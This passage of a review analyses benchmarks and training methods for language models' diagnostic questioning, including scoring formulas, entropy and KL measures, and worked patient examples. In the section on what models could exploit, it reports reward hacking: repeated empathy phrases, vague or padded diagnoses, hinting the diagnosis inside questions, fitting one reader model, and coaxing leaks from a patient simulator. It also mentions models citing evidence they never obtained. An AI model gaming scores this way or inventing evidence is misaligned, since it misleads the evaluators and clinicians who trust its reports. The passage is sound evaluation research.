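Some benchmarks give explicit credit for pertinent negatives. *MedDialBench* (2026) has 85 cases based on OSCE stations, each with 8 to 16 facts that the patient could report, including pertinent negatives. In *MedKGEval* (2025), a history that misses the features needed to distinguish or exclude diseases gets only partial marks.

*MedConsultBench* (Qiao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) defines a minimum set of up to 12 facts for each disease that doctors typically use to support it or rule it out. It counts single facts instead of replies, so "no chest pain" is one unit whether it comes alone or with three other facts. This avoids ClinDEF's problem with bundled questions.

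Unfortunately, their main score for history-taking combines coverage with speed:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{listed facts obtained}}{\text{all listed facts}} \times \frac{20}{\text{turns used}}$$

The 19 models averaged between 0.52 and 0.81. A model that asked one question, obtained one of 12 listed facts and diagnosed on its second turn would score 1/12 × 20/2, or 0.83, which is higher than any of those averages. Like turns per correct diagnosis, the formula can reward a hasty consultation. Scoring only the share of listed facts obtained would give the same consultation a low score of 0.08.

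Qiao and colleagues also measured how much information models collected beyond the list. Relative to the list's importance, this extra information ranged from 0.83 to 1.55 for the models and was 0.033 for real online consultations with doctors. The doctors had a large advantage because the team derived the lists partly from records of such consultations, so the gap can't be read simply as a difference in discipline. A list based on what doctors usually ask can also leave out things they fail to ask about.

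Even with a good list of findings, someone has to decide which ones a question refers to. Chiu and colleagues had two clinicians do this independently for 50 VivaBench cases, and they agreed only moderately (a weighted kappa of 0.655, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). Small differences between models in precision or coverage may therefore reflect how questions were matched to findings more than how well the models chose their questions.

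### When the model already knows the diagnosis

In all these tests, a model may ask poor questions because it suspects the wrong disease. *DiagTrace* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) removes that possibility by giving the model the diagnosis. The model must then recover the investigation that led to it.

DiagTrace, from November 2026, contains 510 published case reports. A language model split each report into events, such as a scan result or a response to a drug, with an average of 11.6 per case. The tested model receives the opening presentation and the final diagnosis, and has 15 turns to request information and submit its reconstruction. A second model holds the events and returns at most one per request.

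Wang and colleagues compare the model's requests with the report by sorting both into ten categories, which they weighted by judgement. Pathology counts for 2, imaging for 1.5, laboratory tests for 1, treatment for 0.75, and the patient's history and the physical examination for 0.5 each. Each category counts only once, however many requests fall into it.

Suppose a report on Lund contains history, laboratory tests, imaging and treatment, in that order, with a total weight of 3.75. The model asks for history, imaging, laboratory tests and a physical examination. Three categories match, with a weight of 3:

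- Precision is 3/3.5, or 86%, because the physical examination was not in the report.
- Coverage is 3/3.75, or 80%, because the model never asked about treatment.
- The order score is 56%. Of the three pairs of matching categories, the model got one the wrong way round (imaging before laboratory tests), and that pair carries the most weight.

Wang and colleagues compared four models, all well behind the best of late 2026, on 225 cases:

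| Measure | GPT-4.1 mini | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Kimi K2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 62.6% | 56.0% | 60.7% | 62.3% |
| Coverage of categories | 52.5% | 58.2% | 57.3% | 67.2% |
| Order | 64.6% | 69.0% | 65.4% | 60.1% |
| Share of events obtained | 57.7% | 66.5% | 65.5% | 66.1% |
| Turns used | 9.9 | 11.3 | 11.9 | 10.3 |

Even when they had the diagnosis, the models missed between a third and a half of the weighted categories. Some of what they missed would not have helped a doctor make the diagnosis, because the reports also describe treatment and recovery. The models asked for pathology in 74% to 86% of the relevant cases, but asked about treatment in only 6% to 24% of the cases that included it. A model can therefore lose coverage by concentrating on the evidence for the disease and not asking about what happened afterwards.

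The order scores are modest, since a random order would score about 50% on average. They are also hard to interpret, because they are measured against the order of the published article, and authors don't always describe a case in the order it happened. Two human reviewers checked the full sequence of events for two cases and found that neither sequence matched the article's order.

A doctor who doesn't yet know what Shorr has must ask about dissection, but a model that has been told the diagnosis is a heart attack has little reason to. DiagTrace therefore tests whether a model knows what evidence supports a disease, but largely doesn't test whether the model would look for evidence against that disease.

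DiagTrace also returns "unavailable" when the report doesn't mention something, even a symptom, so a good question for ruling out a rival diagnosis often gets no information. Between 25% and 35% of the turns before the final one ended with "unavailable".

### Beating a checklist

Wang and colleagues also tested a fixed checklist of 14 requests, a comparison worth copying in other benchmarks. The checklist started with history, physical examination, laboratory tests, microbiology and imaging, and was the same for every patient, regardless of the diagnosis or earlier replies. They ran it on 16 cases, two from each specialty, and cut it short so that it used as many requests as the model it was compared with.

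| Model | Events obtained by the model | Events obtained by the checklist | Difference | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.546 | 0.524 | 0.022 | −0.055 to 0.104 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.638 | 0.540 | 0.097 | −0.019 to 0.216 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.689 | 0.531 | 0.159 | 0.047 to 0.277 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.656 | 0.449 | 0.207 | 0.108 to 0.327 |

Each case has about 11 events, so GPT-4.1 mini's lead over the checklist is roughly a quarter of an event per patient, and Kimi's is about two events. The intervals for GPT-4.1 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 include zero, so those two may be no better than the checklist. Sixteen cases are too few to say much about any one model, but they are enough to show that obtaining half the events in a case takes no clinical reasoning.

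The checklist does well partly because of how DiagTrace answers requests. If several events match, the model holding them returns the earliest one it hasn't released. A vague request for imaging therefore brings back a scan, and repeating it brings back the next one, whereas in a hospital somebody has to decide which part of the body to scan and why.

Qiao and colleagues also tested fixed questions on 50 cases in MedConsultBench, where the simulator releases only facts that fit the type of question. The fixed questions scored 0.32 on the combined measure of coverage and speed, while GPT-5.1 scored 0.81. The gap is much wider than in DiagTrace, but the formula gives a bonus for short consultations, so it is hard to tell how much of the gap comes from better questions.

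## Measuring how much each question narrows the diagnosis

A list of relevant findings usually gives every item the same credit, whether it settles the diagnosis or barely affects it. Some researchers instead score a question by how much the answer reduces uncertainty about which disease the patient has. This requires a probability for each candidate disease before and after the answer, and the score depends heavily on where those probabilities come from.

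### Entropy and information gain

The standard measure of uncertainty is *entropy*, which comes from information theory, the mathematics of communication. For candidate diseases with probabilities $p_1, p_2, \ldots$ it is

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

Entropy is measured in bits. It is 1 bit when two diseases are equally likely, 2 bits when four are, and 0 when the diagnosis is certain. The *information gain* from an answer is the entropy before the answer minus the entropy after it.

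The review *Fifty years of Shannon information theory in assessing the accuracy and agreement* traces the medical use of information theory to a 1971 paper by Good and Card. They wanted to maximise the benefit of the diagnostic process, allowing for its costs, but suggested measures of information as substitutes because benefit is hard to estimate. Benish (2020), in *A Review of the Application of Information Theory to Clinical Diagnostic Testing*, points out that such measures still work when there are several possible diseases or when a test has more than two results.

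Suppose a doctor thinks diseases A and B are equally likely and asks about a symptom that occurs in 99% of patients with A and 50% of patients with B.

| Answer | Chance of this answer | Probability of A afterwards | Entropy afterwards | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 74.5% | 66% | 0.92 bits | 0.08 bits |
| No | 25.5% | 2% | 0.14 bits | 0.86 bits |

A "no" narrows the diagnosis almost eleven times as much as a "yes", because it nearly rules out A. But ClinDEF's positive hit rate would go up for the "yes" and down for the "no".

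The doctor can't know the answer in advance, so the value of asking is the average of the two gains, weighted by how likely each answer is. Here that is 0.745 × 0.08 + 0.255 × 0.86, or about 0.28 bits. The system in *MedKGI* (2025) calculates this average for each symptom it could ask about and picks the symptoms with the highest values.

### When a useful answer raises uncertainty

Suppose a doctor gives acid reflux a 90% chance and a heart attack 10%, which is an entropy of 0.47 bits. Suppose also that heavy sweating is nine times as common in heart attacks as in reflux. If the patient reports heavy sweating, the two diseases become equally likely and the entropy rises to 1 bit. The information gain is −0.53 bits, even though this may be the most important answer in the consultation.

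A second finding of the same strength would raise the probability of a heart attack to 90% and bring the entropy back to 0.47 bits. The two answers would have reversed the diagnosis, but their total information gain would be zero.

Ruhrberg Estévez, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025), in *Timely Clinical Diagnosis through Active Test Selection*, warn that choosing tests by entropy can favour ones that reinforce a confident but wrong belief. They use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence instead, which measures how far the probabilities have moved:

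$$\text{KL} = \sum_i p_i^{\text{after}} \log_2 \frac{p_i^{\text{after}}}{p_i^{\text{before}}}$$

By this measure, the sweating scores 0.74 bits and the complete reversal 2.54 bits. KL divergence has less of an advantage when choosing a question in advance, because its average over all the possible answers equals the expected fall in entropy, provided the probabilities are consistent with one another. The two measures differ when scoring an answer already received, or when the probabilities are inconsistent, as a language model's estimates may well be. KL divergence is also positive for any shift in the probabilities, so an answer that points towards the wrong disease still adds to the score.

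Neither measure accounts for how dangerous a disease is. Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Uncertainty Reduction*, compared two versions of a questioning system. One chose questions to reduce entropy, and the other to reduce a clinical loss that counts both a wrong diagnosis and diseases missing from the final list, with severe ones counting double. Both versions put the right disease first in about 96% of cases, but the entropy version left out 39% of the severe diseases that belonged on the list, while the clinical-loss version left out 30%. That is a real improvement, although the full system's lists average 15 of the 49 possible diseases, which is a lot for a doctor to check.

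Zhou and colleagues also tested the first question on its own. The two ways of choosing it left almost the same average entropy (a difference of 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1), but choosing by clinical loss led to a correct diagnosis 3 percentage points more often. It seems that questions can reduce uncertainty about equally but differ in how much they help.

Entropy also covers only the diseases on the list. If the right one is missing, questions can bring the entropy down to zero and leave the doctor certain of a wrong diagnosis. It is therefore risky to focus too early on separating the leading candidates. In *MeDxAgent*, accuracy differed by 18.1% depending on whether the system began asking questions to separate them at turn 2 or turn 10, and the later start was more accurate.

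### MedConsultBench's information gain efficiency

MedConsultBench, from January 2026, applies information gain to whole consultations. The tested model does not report its own probabilities. After each turn, Qiao and colleagues instead give the transcript so far to a separate scoring model, DistilBERT, a small language model from 2019. It gives each disease $d$ on a fixed list a score $s_d$, which the software converts into a probability:

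$$p_d = \frac{e^{s_d/\tau}}{\sum_k e^{s_k/\tau}}$$

The number $\tau$, called the temperature, controls how strongly the probabilities favour the disease with the highest score. The team set it to 0.7, to match human judgements of uncertainty. The software then works out the entropy $H_t$ after each turn $t$ and averages the falls over all $T$ turns, counting any rise as zero:

$$\text{information gain efficiency} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \max(0,\; H_{t-1} - H_t)$$

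Counting rises in uncertainty as zero avoids penalising a model for exploring. In the reflux example, the first answer would score 0 and the second 0.53, so the reversal would earn some credit.

Counting rises in entropy as zero also means that random fluctuations increase the score. If rises counted as negative, they would cancel out matching falls, and the gains would add up to the total fall in entropy from start to finish. Suppose a model asks twenty useless questions, and the scoring model's entropy alternately rises and falls by 0.05. The consultation scores 0.025 per turn, even though entropy ends where it started. The 19 models in MedConsultBench scored between 0.015 and 0.038, so fluctuations of this size could account for much of a typical score.

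The measured gain also depends on the scoring model's temperature. Suppose the model starts by rating a pulmonary embolism and pneumonia as equally likely for Maria Lund, then scores the embolism one point higher after one answer. At a temperature of 0.7, the embolism's probability is 81% and the gain is 0.29 bits. At a temperature of 1, the same answer gives a probability of 73% and a gain of 0.16 bits.

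The scoring model's medical knowledge is a bigger concern. If the scoring model has not learned that a sore calf can point to a clot in the lung, the tested model gets no credit for asking about Lund's legs. The measure therefore shows how much a consultation reduced DistilBERT's uncertainty. The tested model's uncertainty, or a doctor's, might have fallen by a different amount.

This makes the comparison with humans hard to interpret. Consultations by real doctors scored 0.283, more than seven times the best model's score. The doctors may have asked much better questions. But if DistilBERT was trained on similar records of online consultations, it would also handle the doctors' wording better than a language model's.

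Information gain efficiency adds very little to the ranking of models. Sorting the 19 models by it gives the same order as sorting by their scores for the main diagnosis, except that DeepSeek-R1 and the stronger setting of GPT-5.1 change places. It might be more useful for finding which turns in a consultation helped, if the scoring model were reliable enough.

*CLIMB* (2026) describes a method that needs no scoring model. The model being tested picks each question from a menu, and the software finds the patient records that match all the answers so far, ignoring the opening complaint. If 60 of 100 matching records list a disease, its probability is 60%. The software calculates the gain from every question left on the menu, then compares the gain from the model's choice with the largest gain available to show how much better the model could have done. The method needs a fixed menu and many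 records. *CLIMB* treats the gain as unavailable when fewer than 30 records match.

### Repeated questions

A question the patient has already answered should bring almost no new information, and MedConsultBench counts such questions separately. Software groups questions by meaning, and a question is a repeat if an earlier one is in the same group. Some repeats are useful, because patients remember more when a doctor returns to a subject. Qiao and colleagues therefore call a repeat effective if the reply reveals a new fact from the case or, failing that, if a language model judges that the reply clarified something important. The main measure is the share of all questions that are ineffective repeats.

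Suppose a model asks Lund ten questions, three of which are repeats. One repeat brings out the long flight, and another establishes that the calf pain began before the breathlessness. The third only confirms that she is still out of breath, so the rate of ineffective repeats is 1 in 10, or 10%.

The language model's judgements agreed fairly well with clinicians' (a kappa of 0.75, compared with 0.86 between two clinicians). The way questions are grouped is probably a bigger weakness. If questions about pain spreading to the arm and to the back fall into the same group, a doctor who asks both to check for a heart attack and an aortic dissection appears to be repeating a question.

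### One reader for every history

In *MedDDC-Eval*, Zhang, Quan and colleagues (2026) have each tested model question a simulated patient, then pass the finished conversation to a reader that makes the diagnosis. The reader is always the language model DeepSeek-V3, so a tested model whose conversations lead to better diagnoses must have provided a more useful history, at least for that reader. Ravenda and colleagues did the reverse in their experiment, giving GLM's interviews to many readers.

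MedDDC-Eval, from July 2026, has 170 test cases in Chinese, 100 from hospital records and 70 from online consultations. It reports three scores:

- *Diagnosis* is the F1 score of the reader's diagnoses, compared with the reference diagnoses.
- *Trajectory* is the F1 score of the model's questions, compared with a list of essential questions that medical annotators wrote for each case. Each question can match only one item, so rephrasing it earns nothing extra.
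- *Efficiency* is higher when the model covers those items early.

A weighted total gives diagnosis 50%, trajectory 40% and efficiency 10%.

Zhang and colleagues tested how much the reader matters by comparing each model's own diagnosis with the reader's on the same conversations. The table shows results for six of the eight models on the online consultations.

| Model | F1, own diagnosis | F1, shared reader | Rank among eight |
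|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, after the team's training | 36.5 | 41.8 | 1st, then 1st |
| GPT-5.4 | 30.9 | 35.5 | 3rd, then 6th |
| GLM-5 | 30.5 | 34.3 | 4th, then 7th |
| Qwen3-32B | 29.6 | 39.8 | 5th, then 2nd |
| Llama-3-70B-UltraMedical | 20.8 | 39.5 | 7th, then 3rd |
| Baichuan-M2-32B | 14.5 | 33.5 | 8th, then 8th |

Using the shared reader reversed the order of 10 of the 28 pairs of models on the online consultations, and 5 of 28 on the hospital records. Llama-3-70B-UltraMedical scores poorly when it makes its own diagnosis, but the histories it gathers are at least as useful to the reader as GPT-5.4's.

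The gap between the best and worst models shrank from 22 points to about 8, so on these cases the models differed mainly in how they interpreted a history. In Hx2Dx Arena, by contrast, the weaker models mainly struggled to collect the information. The two benchmarks use different models and cases, so both findings could be right. But DeepSeek-V3 may be unable to make full use of the better histories, which would make the models look more alike than they are.

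Oddly, the reader, DeepSeek-V3, raised every model's score, even that of the much newer GPT-5.4. DeepSeek-V3 may suit these cases, but it also extracts the diagnoses and proposes which ones match the reference answers, so it may be more likely to recognise a diagnosis in its own wording.

Across individual cases, the trajectory score correlated only weakly with whether the reader got the case right (0.15 on the hospital records and 0.10 on the online consultations). A model can ask most of the essential questions without giving the reader the decisive fact, or find that fact after asking only a few. Good coverage of a checklist is therefore weak evidence that a consultation was useful for diagnosis.

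### Training a model with question-level rewards

Researchers can also use these scores to train models. In reinforcement learning, a model tries many consultations, and an algorithm makes the behaviour that earned high rewards more likely. Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B with a reward that combined a reader's diagnosis, coverage of the essential questions, and rules on things such as length and repetition. The model's total score on MedDDC-Eval rose by 9.6 points on the hospital records and 4.6 on the online consultations.

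That reward applies to a whole consultation. If a model asks eight questions and reaches the right diagnosis, all eight get the same credit, including any that were useless. PCQC, short for "privileged counterfactual question credit", gives each question its own. Li, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *PCQC*, published the method in September 2026. It works as follows:

1. At a given point in the consultation, the model being trained proposes four possible questions.
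2. A patient program that has all the facts of the case answers all four.
3. A separate scoring model, Qwen3-14B, reads the conversation with each question and answer added, and estimates the probability of the correct diagnosis from a list of options.
4. Each question earns credit according to how its probability compares with the other three.
5. The consultation continues with the first question only, but the model learns from all four.

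If $u_i$ is the probability of the correct diagnosis after question $i$, the credit is

$$\text{credit}_i = \frac{u_i - \text{mean of the four}}{\text{standard deviation of the four}}$$

Suppose the correct diagnosis for Lund has a probability of 0.70 after a question about her legs, 0.40 after one about fever, 0.40 after one about a cough and 0.30 after one about her diet. The mean is 0.45 and the standard deviation is 0.17. The question about her legs earns a credit of +1.4, those about fever and a cough earn −0.3 each, and the one about her diet earns −0.9.

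PCQC tracks the probability of the correct diagnosis, so it avoids entropy's problem with answers that cast doubt on the leading diagnosis. In the reflux example, if the patient is having a heart attack, the answer about sweating raises the probability of the correct diagnosis from 10% to 50%, and the question earns a lot of credit. PCQC can be used only in training or testing, where the correct diagnosis is known.

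PCQC can still undervalue safety checks. Joseph Shorr's doctor puts the chance of aortic dissection at 10%, then lowers it to about 3% when Shorr says the pain built up gradually. If the only alternative is a heart attack, the correct diagnosis, its probability rises by just 7 points, from 90% to 97%. A question that confirmed the heart attack more strongly would score higher, even if it did less to protect the next patient, who might have a dissection.

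Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, a small model, in several ways and tested it on four sets of multiple-choice cases. The results below for trained models are each averaged over three training runs.

| Training method | Average accuracy | Questions per consultation |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 49.54% | 1.46 |
| Reward for the final diagnosis only | 58.72% | 2.25 |
| ATPO, which explores branching consultations | 58.89% | 1.16 |
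| PCQC | 63.10% | 1.51 |

PCQC scored 4.4 points higher than training on the outcome alone, used 33.1% fewer turns and took about the same computing time. The reduction in turns is less impressive than it sounds, because ATPO asked even fewer questions and the starting model asked about as many as PCQC. It is also doubtful that asking fewer questions is better when each consultation has only one or two.

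Accuracy gains ranged from 0.2 points on one set of cases to over 6 on MedQA, which the team also used to develop the method and choose which version of each model to test. In a comparison of single training runs, only the MedQA gain over outcome-only training was clearly larger than chance would explain. Averaged across three runs, however, the gains were over 5 points on two of the other three sets.

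An experiment on three of the sets gives better evidence that question-level credit helps. Every version tried four full consultations each time it practised on a case. Rewarding only the final diagnosis gave 49.4% accuracy. Adding credit for the question the model actually asked raised this to 54.2%, and PCQC reached 59.6%. The three results come from different points in training (after 75, 100 and 222 updates respectively), so the comparison isn't perfectly even.

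Li and colleagues also checked whether the questions that the scoring model rated highly led to better diagnoses. For each of 128 cases, they generated four opening questions and continued the consultation eight times from each question. Consultations that began with the highest-rated question ended in the right diagnosis 65.1% of the time, compared with 60.9% for the average question. The 95% confidence interval for the difference is 1.4 to 7.0 percentage points, so the ratings give some information about a question's value, but not much.

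### What a model could learn to exploit

A model that trains against a fixed scorer may learn to raise its score instead of learning how to question patients. In PCQC, the scoring model reads the question as well as the answer, so "Is your leg sore, as it often is with a pulmonary embolism?" could raise the probability of an embolism whatever Lund replies. A model that has already guessed the right disease could therefore earn credit for the guess by naming the disease in a question. The same kind of hint could influence MedDDC-Eval's reader. In the *MedClarify* (2026) system, the doctor model is not allowed to reveal its suspected diagnosis in a question.

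Models have found loopholes like this in practice. *Doctor-R1* (2025) reports that early in training a model repeated sympathetic remarks, which raised its empathy score but gathered little information. In *Reinforcement Learning for Evidence-Seeking Diagnostic Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2026), models added rare diseases to every answer or gave diagnoses vague enough to match many diseases. The researchers then compared each answer with the rival diagnoses doctors had considered in that case, and penalised answers as too vague if they also matched most of the rivals.

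Rewarding speed can also make a model's diagnoses worse. When Zhang and colleagues removed the reader's diagnosis from their training reward, the model's efficiency score on the hospital records rose from 82.9 to 90.8, but its diagnosis score fell from 44.6 to 36.4.

A model may also learn to write histories that suit one particular reader model. Zhang and colleagues trained their model with rewards from DeepSeek-V3.2 and tested it with a related model, DeepSeek-V3, as the reader. On the online consultations, it beat GPT-5.4 by 6.3 points on diagnosis. When GPT-5.4 replaced DeepSeek-V3 as the reader, the lead in total score fell from 3.6 points to 0.44. The other two components of the total score did not change, so the lead on diagnosis must have almost disappeared. With the original Qwen3-32B as the reader, it was about 3 points.

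The trained model may have adapted to DeepSeek's way of reading, or GPT-5.4 may be especially good at interpreting conversations it conducted itself. The change of reader had less effect on the trained model's improvement over the untrained Qwen3-32B. With GPT-5.4 as the reader, that improvement was 4.8 points on the online consultations, slightly more than before, and 7.6 on the hospital records, down from 9.6. Training evidently made the histories more useful to other readers as well, but the ranking of two unrelated models on history-taking can depend on which model reads the histories. Benchmarks that use a shared reader should therefore report results from several readers, including at least one from a developer whose models played no part in the training.

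PCQC's accuracy figures avoid this problem because the trained model makes the final diagnosis itself and the scoring model plays no part in the test. However, the same patient program answers questions in both training and testing. When Li and colleagues checked 512 of its answers, 117 were unsupported by the case, went beyond what the question asked or gave clues to the correct option. A model could learn which wordings make that program reveal too much, which would raise its accuracy without improving its questioning. Testing the trained model with a different patient program would show whether this had happened.

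## Scoring the quality of reasoning with a rubric

Coverage and information gain measure the questions a model asks and the facts it obtains, but a model can gather every relevant fact and still draw the wrong conclusion. Several benchmarks therefore also score its reasoning with a rubric, a list of criteria with points for each. A language model reads the consultation and awards the points, much as an OSCE examiner does when watching one.

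### ClinDEF's diagnostic quality score

Tang and colleagues give each ClinDEF consultation that ends in a diagnosis a *diagnostic quality score* (DQS) out of 100. The examiner models read the transcript together with the notes that the tested model writes before each action. They mark seven dimensions:

| Dimension | Maximum | What earns full marks |
|---|---|---|
| Chief complaint | 10 | Asking about onset, location, severity, triggers and so on, and spotting a warning sign |
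| History | 10 | Covering present and past illness, medication, allergies, family and social history |
| Evidence chain | 20 | Backing every judgement with a symptom, sign or test result |
| Tests | 10 | Choosing tests that fit the suspected diseases, with reasons and no needless extras |
| Differential diagnosis | 10 | Ranking at least three plausible diseases, including any dangerous but treatable one |
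| Correctness | 30 | Naming a disease that fits all the evidence, marked "preliminary" if the evidence is thin |
| Uncertainty | 10 | Saying what is in doubt, planning how to resolve it, and explaining the risks to the patient |

Five models act as examiners. For each dimension, Tang and colleagues discard the highest and lowest marks and average the other three, so marks of 4, 6, 6, 7 and 10 become 6.3. The DQS is the sum of the seven averages.

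Take the model that diagnosed Maria Lund's pulmonary embolism after three questions, a D-dimer test and a CT scan. Suppose its notes also listed pneumonia and a heart attack, without comparing the evidence for them. Another model asks the same three questions but never thinks of an embolism. It orders a blood test for inflammation, which comes back raised, and diagnoses pneumonia. An examiner might mark the two consultations like this:

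| Dimension | Embolism | Pneumonia | Reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chief complaint | 6 | 6 | Both covered the main features but not the severity |
| History | 2 | 2 | Both asked only about the present illness |
| Evidence chain | 20 | 15 | No fever or chest examination supports pneumonia |
| Tests | 8 | 6 | The D-dimer was arguably unnecessary, but the other model never tested for a clot |
| Differential diagnosis | 8 | 0 | The other model left out the most dangerous possibility |
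| Correctness | 30 | 4 | Missing an embolism could kill the patient |
| Uncertainty | 2 | 2 | Neither mentioned any doubt |
| **Total** | **76** | **35** | |

The model that diagnosed pneumonia lost marks in four dimensions for a single mistake, failing to consider an embolism. Of the 41 points separating the two models, 15 come from dimensions other than correctness. A wrong diagnosis can therefore lower a model's score by more than the 30 points the rubric assigns to correctness.

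The prompt also gives the examiners the right diagnosis, so they have it when they judge whether a list of possible diseases is reasonable.

Two of ClinDEF's published consultations end in a wrong diagnosis, and the examiners marked them very differently. Llama 4 Scout, which missed the child's rickets, still received 8 out of 10 for its differential diagnosis and 10 out of 30 for correctness. Qwen3-8B mistook a lung disease caused by dust for tuberculosis and received 0 for its differential and 4 for correctness, although it had considered heart failure, pneumonia and several other conditions in its notes. It may have lost all its differential marks under a rule that gives 0 to any doctor who overlooks the most dangerous explanation for the symptoms.

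### Weak histories and little doubt

The table shows the average marks of three of the 15 models, with the range across all of them.

| Dimension | Maximum | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5-mini | Qwen2.5-7B | Range, 15 models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chief complaint | 10 | 5.2 | 5.6 | 5.2 | 4.1–6.3 |
| History | 10 | 2.6 | 2.9 | 3.8 | 2.4–3.8 |
| Evidence chain | 20 | 18.1 | 17.5 | 12.7 | 12.7–18.1 |
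| Tests | 10 | 9.3 | 8.9 | 7.4 | 7.4–9.3 |
| Differential diagnosis | 10 | 8.0 | 8.1 | 5.4 | 4.9–8.1 |
| Correctness | 30 | 24.0 | 22.5 | 15.9 | 15.9–24.0 |
| Uncertainty | 10 | 2.7 | 4.0 | 2.4 | 2.0–4.0 |
| **Total** | **100** | **70.0** | **69.5** | **52.7** | **52.7–70.0** |

These figures come from the paper's appendix, where the parts add up to the totals apart from rounding. The main results table has the same 15 totals but matches six of them to different models. GPT-5-mini, for example, has 63.7 there instead of 69.5. Somebody seems to have sorted the totals from highest to lowest and put them beside a list of models already sorted by accuracy. Anyone who used that column would find an almost perfect match between quality and accuracy.

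The models did well on evidence and tests but poorly on history. The examiners were prompted to give 2 points for each part of the history, so average scores of 2.4 to 3.8 mean that most consultations covered only one or two of the six parts. Tang and colleagues call this a universal deficiency in a fundamental clinical skill.

However, the tested models had no instruction to take a full history. Their prompt was to rule out similar diseases and make a diagnosis, asking one question per turn. A model that averages six turns can't ask about medication, allergies, family and social history without giving up most of its other questions. The answers might not help much either, since the patient agent may well make them up.

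The omissions would still matter with a real patient. Lund takes a contraceptive pill, which raises the risk of a clot, and a doctor needs to know about allergies before prescribing anything. But the low marks show only that models skip these questions when the prompt doesn't ask for them. Adding a sentence that does would test whether the models can do better.

The uncertainty score has a similar problem. Tang and colleagues found that models gave definite diagnoses on incomplete evidence, and describe this overconfidence as a possible safety risk. Under the rubric, a doctor who does not discuss the risks with the patient can score at most 3 out of 10 for uncertainty. But ClinDEF doesn't let the model discuss risks. The model can only ask questions, order tests or give a diagnosis, which has to be "a single, specific disease name".

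A model can still express doubt in its notes, and some evidently did. GPT-4.1-mini received 6 for uncertainty in the dislocated lens case, although the published transcript doesn't discuss risks, so the examiners did not always enforce the limit. The required format may also lower the correctness score, which can't exceed 25 if the evidence is insufficient and the model doesn't call its diagnosis preliminary. A low uncertainty score could therefore come from an overconfident model or from one that followed its instructions. A final message to the patient, with a plan in case the diagnosis is wrong, would help distinguish the two.

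### How much the score adds to accuracy

Scoring both reasoning and accuracy would add little if good reasoning and correct diagnoses always went together. The table shows how closely the rankings of the 15 models on different parts of the DQS match their ranking on accuracy, using Spearman correlations calculated here from the published averages.

| Part of the DQS | Rank correlation with accuracy |
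|---|---|
| Whole score | 0.92 |
| Everything except correctness | 0.86 |
| Correctness | 0.95 |
| Evidence chain | 0.90 |
| Chief complaint | 0.45 |
| History | 0.03 |

The total score ranks the models in almost the same order as accuracy does. Some agreement is expected because correctness supplies 30 of the 100 points, but removing those points lowers the correlation only to 0.86. The evidence chain score, which comes closest to measuring reasoning itself, also gives nearly the same ranking as accuracy. This could be partly because the examiners knew the right answer, which makes a confident argument for the wrong disease easier to fault.

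GPT-5-mini is the main exception. It ranked seventh in accuracy but second on the DQS, and it would rank first without the correctness points. It had the highest average marks for its differential diagnoses and its handling of uncertainty.

The history score is almost unrelated to accuracy. Qwen2.5-7B was the least accurate of the 15 models and had the best history score. The history score therefore adds information that accuracy doesn't provide, but it hardly affects the total because the highest and lowest history scores differ by only 1.4 points. Correctness and the evidence chain account for 13.5 of the about 17 points between Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen2.5-7B on the total score. A dimension's influence on a ranking depends on how much the models differ in it, as well as on its maximum score.

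Averages for 15 models can't show whether reasoning and correctness are also correlated across individual consultations. Researchers could check by comparing reasoning scores only among consultations with a correct diagnosis. If those scores still varied widely, and doctors agreed with the differences, the rubric would be detecting lucky or careless successes that accuracy doesn't measure. Having some examiners mark the reasoning without knowing the answer would also help.

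### Evidence from the dialogue

ROUNDS-Bench has a narrower way to detect unsupported diagnoses. The model must list three pieces of evidence for its diagnosis, and Zhan and colleagues accept only findings that the simulated patient provided during the dialogue. If the model cites an X-ray it never requested, they treat the evidence as invented.

DeepSeek-v3 acts as examiner and gives the evidence 2 points if all three items are genuine and clearly support the diagnosis. It gives 1 point if only one or two do, or if the link is weak, and 0 if none do. Zhan and colleagues report two measures:

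$$\text{strict evidence quality} = \frac{\text{cases with 2 points for evidence}}{\text{all cases}}$$

$$\text{fully supported accuracy} = \frac{\text{cases with 2 points and an exactly correct diagnosis}}{\text{all cases}}$$

Strict evidence quality fell by an average of 24.36 percentage points, almost twice the fall in accuracy, when models had to ask for information instead of receiving the full case. Some of this drop in evidence quality is unsurprising, because a model with the full case can pick its three items from everything known about the patient.

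It is not entirely clear how strictly the examiner checked the source of the evidence. Zhan and colleagues describe matching each item to the dialogue, but the criterion in their published scoring prompt is whether "the case" supports the item. If the examiner applied only that prompt, a model could get credit for correctly guessing a finding it had never obtained.

Gemini 2.5 Pro diagnosed 49.4% of cases correctly and had full support in 42.5%. Zhan and colleagues subtract one from the other and conclude that about 7% of its cases had a correct diagnosis without full support. In fact 7% is the lowest possible figure, because some of the fully supported diagnoses may have been wrong. Suppose the results for 100 patients were:

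| | Full support | Less than full support | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnosis | 32 | 17 | 49 |
| Wrong diagnosis | 10 | 41 | 51 |
| **Total** | **42** | **58** | **100** |

Seventeen patients had a correct diagnosis without full support, but subtracting the totals gives only 49 − 42 = 7. The two numbers would match only if every fully supported diagnosis were correct. The published rates alone place the true figure for Gemini anywhere from 6.9% to 49.4%.

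Subtracting the evidence score from accuracy gives an impossible negative share of patients for DeepSeek-v3, whose evidence score was higher than its accuracy of 46.2%. Eight of the 15 models in the results table have an evidence score above their accuracy, so fully supported but wrong diagnoses must be fairly common. Fully supported accuracy avoids the problem because it counts only cases where the diagnosis is both correct and fully supported. Zhan and colleagues plot it for every model but do not give the numbers.

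They also give two different evidence scores for DeepSeek-v3. In the text they report 54.3% and call it the highest of any model, but in the table the score is 50.2%, below Qwen3-14B (52.1%) and Qwen3-32B (51.3%). Their praise for DeepSeek-v3 as the most rigorous model depends on the figure in the text being correct.

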